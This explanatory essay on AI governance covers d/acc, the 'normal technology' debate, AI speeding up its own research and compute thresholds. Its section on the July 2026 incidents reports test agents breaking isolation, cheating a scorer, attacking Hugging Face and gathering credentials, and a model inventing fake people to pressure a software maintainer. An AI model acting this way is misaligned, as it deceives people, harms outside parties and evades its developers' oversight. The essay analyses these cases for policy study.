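A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from arming them. The armed forces resented the locks, and for years the codes may have been all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features work badly when engineers add them late, which is a reason to develop them early.

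A *defensive technology* limits the harm a risky technology can do without altering it, as a vaccine does with a virus. For example, a large quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in current use, so cryptographers are designing replacements that it could not break, and they want these in place before anyone builds such a computer.

A *substitute technology* does the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant. Solar power shows that people can deliberately speed up a technology. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Governments paid much of the cost of the early, expensive panels because they wanted an alternative to fossil fuels.

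Sandberg would put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing dangerous ones, partly because of the unilateralist's curse. If 20 laboratories can each build something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. The same effect makes protective technologies more likely to be developed. If 20 funders each have only a 5% chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, there is a 64% chance that at least one funds it.

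Sandbrink and colleagues offer the approach as one perspective among several, useful only where people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. They think both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name for the approach but keeps the same categories.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, turned the idea into a political philosophy in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) reported was a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He called the philosophy "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

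Much of Buterin's essay on techno-optimism could have been written by Andreessen. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes passages in which Buterin calls the costs of even a decade's delay "incredibly high" and says he is very uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies maximising profit will not find the right direction by themselves. He wants more technology that makes defence easier than attack, and he wants it to work without a powerful central authority, because the people at the centre may be the danger.

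Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. People own pocket air testers that receive an update for the new virus within a day, and filters already clean most indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected, and the outbreak dies out in two months without a lockdown.

AI safety researchers objected that the technologies favored in Buterin's first essay might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might be six years away. In that case, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow down bad ones. Buterin found this objection compelling, and his follow-up offers two ways to slow bad technologies.

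Buterin would start with liability, which lets people sue for the damage an AI causes. He would put much of it on users, since they decide what an AI does, and customers who fear a lawsuit will look for products that reliably follow instructions. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold developers liable, along with companies that offer AI as a service. More unusually, he suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers against AI attacks, no matter who built the AI.

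However, people can sue only after harm has occurred, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Buterin also thinks that armed forces are the most likely to build a catastrophic superintelligence, and that governments would exempt them from ordinary rules. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would choose a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years.

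Manufacturers would put a secure component in every industrial AI chip, but not in consumer devices. The chip would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could keep all of them running or none, and could not exempt an army or punish one country.

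Since a chip would need all three signatures, any one of these bodies could stop most of the world's large-scale AI by refusing to sign. That is a lot of power to give three institutions, particularly for someone who distrusts central power. The all-or-nothing design limits how they could abuse it, but a body could still threaten a shutdown to get something else it wanted.

Buterin calls liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will run on a laptop in about five years. They are meant to allow time to build defences against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people.

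Buterin disagrees here with Miotti and other advocates of a ban. He thinks holding back a technology can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but not forever, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in some form, and hopes it will closely combine people and machines. A supporter of a ban could fairly answer that his plan relies on unbuilt defences against an opponent nobody has faced.

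### Objections to the scheme

Differential development requires knowing in advance which technologies are dangerous, and experts have a poor record at this. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

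A technology's dangers are easier to foresee when they follow from its defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones long before anyone built a bomb. Dangers are also easier to foresee when a technology improves in small steps and spreads slowly. AI's overall progress follows fairly smooth trends, but its dangers are harder to foresee because particular skills can surprise developers, as Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks did, and a new model can reach millions of people within days.

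Even people who agree on the facts may disagree about what counts as defence. Nielsen notes that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, since the Soviet Union could no longer retaliate effectively. He has heard some well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Bostrom recommended surveillance as a way of reducing risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen proposes that independent evaluators keep reassessing each line of work. This would work better for research grants, which a funder can end, than for discoveries that scientists have already published.

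Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, objects that most risky technologies are also valuable. Bostrom's clearest example avoids this difficulty because the benefit is small. He advises against research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make bombs much easier to build but nuclear power only slightly cheaper. DNA synthesis machines are a harder case because researchers use them to develop vaccines, but a terrorist could use them to make a virus. Bostrom only advises people to think twice before speeding up their development.

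Safety technologies partly answer Crawford's objection. Sandberg suggests better software for checking DNA orders, so that suppliers can refuse dangerous sequences and still serve other customers. The objection is therefore stronger against slowing risky technologies than against speeding up protective ones. Where no safeguard exists, a government still has to weigh the lives a technology would save against the deaths it might cause, and the theory does not provide estimates of either.

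Nielsen's more basic complaint is that the approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology. Each new safeguard gives more influence to the people who understand and build such technology, while everyone else has to live with the results. Nielsen thinks the approach's supporters closely resemble, in this respect, people who want almost no limits at all.

The theory's supporters have a partial reply. Bostrom also recommends peace, international cooperation and strong democratic traditions. In their announcement of the 2022 paper, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include the design of institutions. Buterin wants the tools to be open, so that anyone can inspect and run them. But most people can't inspect an air tester's code, so they would still have to trust experts. A ban would also need technical experts to define a forbidden system and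 find out whether somebody is building one.

Bostrom concedes that developing a defence first works only if a defence is possible. If destroying something remains easier than protecting it, however far technology advances, changing the order of development only delays the danger.

### Whether AI fits the scheme

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He wrote that it had dangers of its own, but that people would have to face those at some point, and a superintelligence could help with everything else. His main worry was nanotechnology, specifically tiny machines that could copy themselves and destroy the biosphere. A superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period before people had defences against them.

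Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential development, and suggests that this is because people's fears have changed. In the early 2000s, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI. Nielsen also disputes Bostrom's reasoning, because a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. Yet Nielsen finds it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to protect themselves from other technologies. If so, a permanent ban on superintelligence would remove the threat it poses but also the best defence against those technologies.

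Sandberg warns that the scheme works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. A frontier model is an extreme case. In the virus example, funders could speed up the vaccine because it was a separate project, but a model that can both find and repair software flaws brings the threat and the defence at the same time.

The outcome depends on who gets the model and how fast they can act. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to fix many and then get millions of people to install the fixes. If a developer gave the model to software maintainers a few months before anyone else, defenders would be ahead again, at least until a rival released something similar.

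People can also apply the scheme to lines of research within AI. Many safety researchers want faster progress on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, relative to progress on raw capability. For superintelligence, this order matters most because the danger would come from the system itself, and a safety method developed afterwards could be too late. But the two lines of research are hard to separate. Training a model on human judgements of its answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped turn language models into commercial products.

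Buterin's position on how selective a slowdown needs to be has shifted. In December 2025 Senator Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, the buildings that house the chips for training and running AI. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* reports that Buterin preferred to build a way to pause AI but leave it running for the time being. By November 2026 he was calling a slower build-up of computing power "quite net good", according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026).

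Slowing data centres slows medical AI as well as dangerous AI, so it looks like the undifferentiated restraint that d/acc was meant to avoid. Buterin argues that little would be lost. He expects better algorithms to let existing data centres do in four years, or probably less, what bigger ones could do in two. A one-year delay to AI would hold back science by much less than a year, because research has many other bottlenecks. The delay would also give people more time to protect computers and prepare for biological threats.

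The weak point in this argument is that defenders use AI too. If AI does most of the work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, slower data centres will delay defences about as much as threats, as in the table row where both arrive five years late. But if the main delays come from installing repairs, fitting air filters and building vaccine factories, that work can continue while AI is delayed, and the gap shrinks.

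## Whether AI differs from earlier technologies

Societies already have ways to deal with a new technology that sometimes causes harm. Courts hold users and makers responsible, specialist regulators supervise each industry, and engineers study accidents and improve the design. If these methods work for AI, it needs no special rules. A difference between AI and earlier technologies therefore matters here only if it makes one of these methods fail.

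People who favour special rules point to five differences:

- An AI system can pursue a goal without a human operator and choose its own steps, so a court may find nobody who decided on a harmful act.
- One system works across most fields, so it doesn't fall under any single industry's regulator.
- AI can speed up its own development, which makes past progress a poor guide to when a new danger will arrive.
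- Some failures could be permanent, such as human extinction, and nobody could learn from them.
- AI may change faster than institutions can investigate an accident and rewrite their rules.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Electricity | The internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals without an operator | No | Spread unaided, but have no plan | No | No, though it carries worms that spread unaided | Yes |
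| One system serves most fields | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeds up its own development | No | No | Slightly | Somewhat | Partly |
| Failure could be permanent | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Disputed |
| Outruns institutions | Yes, in the 1940s | Yes, in an outbreak | No | At times | Disputed |

Permanence is the least distinctive of the five. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could also do permanent damage, which is why governments tightly control enriched uranium and dangerous pathogens. AI doesn't have to be unique in this respect to deserve similar controls, but somebody has to show that it could cause permanent damage.

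Rapid development isn't new either. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. But only a few states could build a bomb, so diplomats knew whom to negotiate with.

Earlier technologies were also general, but AI is more so. Electricity serves nearly every industry, but somebody has to design a separate appliance for each job, and a regulator can inspect one appliance without judging electricity as a whole. A frontier model can already do many jobs when it is released, including some that its developer doesn't know about. Self-acceleration also has precedents, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers, though people still did the research. AI would be unique if it did all of the research itself, and no company has reported that.

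Autonomy is the clearest difference in kind. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, spread to thousands of computers without further instructions, but it could not devise a new method when its existing ones failed. A pathogen can evolve around a vaccine, but only by blind trial and error. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long series of actions, can detect an obstacle and plan a way around it.

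### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known argument against treating AI as a special case comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their view allows for large effects, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

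Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI will change society slowly because the change depends on three processes, each with its own pace: researchers invent better models, companies turn them into products, and people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. The last step took about forty years with electric motors, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect lags of decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. They also think that test scores mislead people about the pace of change, because the scores mostly track invention. For example, passing a bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job.

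Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A very capable model still needs access to accounts, money or machines, and people decide how much of each to give it. Companies have a commercial reason to be careful, since a sensible employer won't give large jobs to a system that misbehaves in small ones. Human abilities also keep growing, because people can use the new tools. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

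Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm. A restriction on who may build powerful models has to be enforced everywhere, even as training gets cheaper, and it leaves everyone dependent on a few companies. It also fails to prevent much of the misuse. A request to a model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud whichever model was used. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore strengthen defences of that kind and collect better evidence about accidents. Buterin wants many of the same defences but would also keep the option of a worldwide pause.

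*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* was published in September 2025 as a companion to the original essay. Interest in the essay had risen after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and the guide cautioned new supporters that they might have misunderstood the thesis. A single model, whether weak or impressive, is not evidence for or against it. This position is consistent, but the guide also accepts that the worldview is almost tautological, which makes it hard to say what would refute it.

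Persuasion's reply to Miotti attacks the idea of superintelligence more directly, arguing that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and that nobody can measure machines and people on one scale. It also argues that programs that write programs are nothing new. Since the days of Fortran, an early programming language, software has turned short commands into long sequences of machine operations, and instructing a chatbot in English is the end point of that development. The reply rules out runaway improvement because nearly all real processes settle into a steady state. It dismisses as "preposterous" the idea that AI systems will develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

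The point about intelligence is a problem for lawmakers who have to define superintelligence, but it has little bearing on danger. A system can be better than any human at breaking into computers even if there is no single scale of intelligence. The comparison with Fortran is weak because a translation program carries out a method that a programmer has chosen, whereas an AI doing research would have to find a better one. Where improvement stops matters more than the fact that it surely will stop eventually, since a nuclear chain reaction also stops, but only after the explosion.

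Whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them is something people can observe, and two safety tests in July 2026 produced relevant evidence.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the agents found one another, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

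The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. But they believed that the automatic scorer would reject these answers, and most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

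Hundreds of AI agents attacked an outside company to defeat a check they wrongly believed the scorer made. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

No human had directed the attack, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The attack is good evidence that agents can pursue an aim over several days by means their developer never chose. The evidence that they form ambitions of their own is weaker, because most of what they did was meant to get a good score, which was a distorted version of the task they had been given. Greenblatt also reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group. That is closer to what Miotti fears,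 since such access is useful for almost any goal.

The incident can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and one internal research model did nearly all of the damage. The agents could also do a very large amount of reasoning, and 93% of the problems they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

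The second case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July its staff ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and later found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute as finding no real-world harm and urging caution in interpreting the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out one reason for caution, which is that the testers had deliberately given the model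 internet access and run it without its usual cyber safeguards.

The institute was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real people. Knowingly attacking real people would be a more serious fault than mistaking them for part of a test, which better information might be enough to correct.

Severe cases seem to be rare. After four earlier incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic searched its records for others and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four and nothing else as serious. This evidence is imperfect because the reviewer came from the same family of models that misbehaved. Companies also run so many agents that even a very rare failure will sometimes happen.

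Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably describe all this as normal, since the products failed in testing, the harm was limited, and the developers tightened their monitoring. But learning from an accident depends on finding out why it happened. In many countries the law gives air-crash investigators access to the wreckage and the flight recorder. METR and Redwood worked under an agreement with OpenAI that excluded questions about the company's safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

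### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most striking figure of 2026 concerns pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers usually express it as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln p over all N pieces of text

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Small changes in loss can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do.

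*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This shows that something sped up, but not that AI caused it. The ratio is high partly because the earlier rate was low. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of its progress came from later stages of training. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed a long-standing problem with pretraining and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with more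 computing power. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation to a smaller extent, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure also omits reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and reward that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve with the article, and the curve also falls over time.

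METR's study of Anthropic addresses the cause more directly. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

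That estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

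Another possible explanation is a one-time gain from reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced these models. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed once, in late 2025, and this may have been the same gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support, having found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. More data should separate the two explanations, because progress would stay at a steady, faster rate after a single gain, whereas self-acceleration should keep increasing the rate.

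Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. It is puzzling that progress had only doubled. They may have overestimated, but a bottleneck could also explain it. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI made the work it affects 12 times as fast, it would need to affect only 52% of research work to make research 1.9 times as fast overall. Making that 52% infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.1 times. But if AI made 90% of the work 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 5.7 times. The share of research that AI can do therefore matters more than how fast AI does it.

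That share is growing unevenly. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, and people remained central to the work. In an earlier METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The best two managed improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%, and human volunteers would have needed roughly $2,500 for each percentage point. But the volunteers had already made the process about 30 times faster, so the easy gains were gone, and stronger models have come out since.

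Together, these findings make it likely that AI already speeds up AI research, though the size of the effect is uncertain. None of them shows AI research running without people.

### How quickly AI is spreading

Bengio and colleagues reported that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI at the end of 2025. This fast adoption doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns the slower process of organisations rebuilding their work around a technology. For example, a doctor can consult a chatbot every day in a hospital that still runs as it did before.

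One reason to expect that step to be slow is that AI does less well at real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares influential forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and concludes that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Naam finds that the gap is widening, and attributes this partly to tests that favour clear-cut tasks a computer can grade.

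However, slow adoption is only a partial answer to people who fear superintelligence. It delays AI's benefits and its effects on jobs, but AI, like nuclear weapons, can be dangerous without spreading through the economy. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a developer's own research systems, and the main model involved was never on sale. Self-acceleration depends on adoption in a handful of AI companies, which has been very fast. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

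### What would count against each view

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, models will keep doing better on tests while hospitals, courts and factories change slowly. Accidents will happen, but people will contain them and fix the cause. Rapid progress in mathematics or programming is compatible with this view. Evidence against it would include AI taking over most medical or legal work within a few years, or agents keeping money or computers after their operators had tried to shut them down. A developer whose progress kept accelerating after people stopped taking part in the research would be stronger evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect human institutions to set the pace.

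Miotti's view implies that control gets harder as models improve. On this view, incidents should become more serious even as companies add safeguards, and research should speed up further as AI does more of it. The view would be less plausible if AI did most of the research at several companies and progress stayed steady, or if a series of increasingly capable models behaved better in situations they didn't recognise as tests.

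Neither side expects the models of 2026 to cause a catastrophe, so a few years without one would do little to settle the disagreement. How quickly developers catch the next breach would be better evidence. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents and has since expanded its monitoring. Stopping a similar attempt within minutes would support Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in resilience, while Miotti's view would gain support if stronger agents went unnoticed for longer.

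## Rules on uses, on scale and on pace

A law that fines employers for using software to read workers' moods restricts AI, and so does a law that closes every large data centre. Someone could easily support one and oppose the other. To see what a proposed rule would stop, it helps to separate what it applies to from how strict it is.

A rule on AI can apply to at least six kinds of thing, and each gives officials something different to check.

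| What the rule applies to | Example | What officials have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A ban on inferring employees' emotions | What a customer does with the system |
| Capability | A ban on superintelligence | What the system can do, including things nobody has tried |
| Training scale | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | How much computing went into the model |
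| Method | A ban on AI building its successor without people | How the developer runs its research |
| Pace | A 60-day wait before a new model may help build the next | Dates, and what the model did in between |
| Physical inputs | Export controls on AI chips | Shipments and buildings |

Physical inputs are the easiest to check, since customs officers can count shipments of chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. But they are only loosely tied to any particular harm, because hospitals and hackers can use the same chips. Capabilities are tied much more closely to harm, but they are much harder to measure.

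Strictness varies just as widely. For a training run of 10^26 operations, a disclosure rule only requires the developer to tell the public or the government about the run. A testing rule requires the developer to look for dangers, or to let others look, but may not specify what happens if they find some. A licensing rule stops the developer from proceeding until an official agrees. A waiting period delays the run but doesn't require anyone's agreement. A temporary halt stops everyone until a set date or until they meet some condition, and a permanent ban has no end date. This order from least to most strict is only rough, since a licence that officials never grant is effectively a ban, and an applicant might prefer a fixed wait of 60 days to a year of paperwork.

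Many proposals combine several of these rules. In February 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI gave the US State Department a report it had commissioned. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Act Quickly to Avoid Risks From AI, Report Says*, the report recommended making it illegal to train a model above a certain amount of computing power, and requiring government permission above a lower amount. It also suggested that officials urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

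### Banned uses in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the best-known list of banned uses. Article 5 forbids companies and public bodies to sell or use AI for these practices:

- manipulating people covertly or deceptively in a way that causes significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
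- predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce someone's race, politics, trade union membership, religion or sexuality
- identifying people at a distance in public places, in real time, for law enforcement, with exceptions such as finding a kidnap victim or preventing a terrorist attack

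These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but they left the bans in place. They also agreed to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

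Article 5 permanently bans certain uses of AI, which is the strictest kind of rule, but it leaves nearly all of AI alone. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether staff look cheerful, but a lorry maker may still sell one that detects when the driver is falling asleep. Courts and regulators can apply such rules without deciding how capable a system is, because they are judging how it was used. Article 5 is the simplest example already in force of how a society can reject some AI and keep the rest.

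It does little to prevent the dangers that worry Miotti. A ban on a use only works if someone chooses that use, and nobody had chosen to use OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The Act also exempts military AI and most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, the stage at which that attack happened.

### Thresholds of training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models, whatever those models are used for, have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They use it because developers can estimate it before training starts and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

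The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The developer may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

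California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish certain information with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers. Violations can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and a developer that complies with it may train any model.

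#### Working out the number

Engineers estimate the training compute of a standard language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, typically a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model does about 2 operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

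A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

and one with 405 billion parameters and the same amount of text needs

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

These are roughly the sizes of two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller is below the European threshold and the larger is well above it. Neither is close to California's threshold, which the larger would reach only if it were trained on about 41 trillion tokens.

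An inspector could check the developer's figure against its equipment. Suppose a company has 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large run. Training the larger model would take about 66 days. If the company's electricity bills show that the chips ran at full power for six months, the figure is probably wrong, or the company also trained something else.

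#### Why a fixed line drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI has estimated that, for language models, the amount needed fell by almost two-thirds a year over roughly the decade to 2023. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer could match the larger model with

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

That is less than half of the European threshold, so a developer could match the first model's ability without taking on the duties that applied to that model. This would become possible after about 14 months.

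Lowering the threshold every year to compensate would soon cover much smaller developers. After four years of tripling, the same ability would take about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, which 200 of those chips could do in about two months. Many start-ups could afford that. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this difficulty against restricting who may build powerful models.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. When EU lawmakers settled on 10^25 operations in 2023, hardly any model had exceeded it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that did, many of them no longer near the frontier. The threshold also measures only training, so it omits the computing time a model spends on each problem after release, which affects what the model can do.

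These faults matter less if the threshold only decides which models get a closer look. A developer caught by mistake has some extra paperwork, and the Commission can still pick up a dangerous model below the threshold. California has told its technology department to review the state's definitions every year from 2027. The same faults would be much more serious in a legal cap. Gladstone suggested that the cap could be set just above the computing that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had needed. That would have outlawed most of the leading models released since, including harmless ones. Models under the cap would still have become more capable, because two years of tripling efficiency would let a developer do at the cap what had previously taken nine times as much computing.

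### Voluntary review in the United States

The federal government has chosen a lighter approach. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with instructions to agencies to protect military and civilian government computers.

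The part about new models applies to models with a particular capability, carrying out cyberattacks. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security were to design classified tests of how well a model can do this, and decide what score makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, the original plan was for 90 days, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness.

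Testing a model's hacking ability addresses the danger more directly than counting operations does, and it would catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But the tests are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the threshold for hacking ability is set correctly. Developers can also decline to take part. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out, the signed order expressly says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

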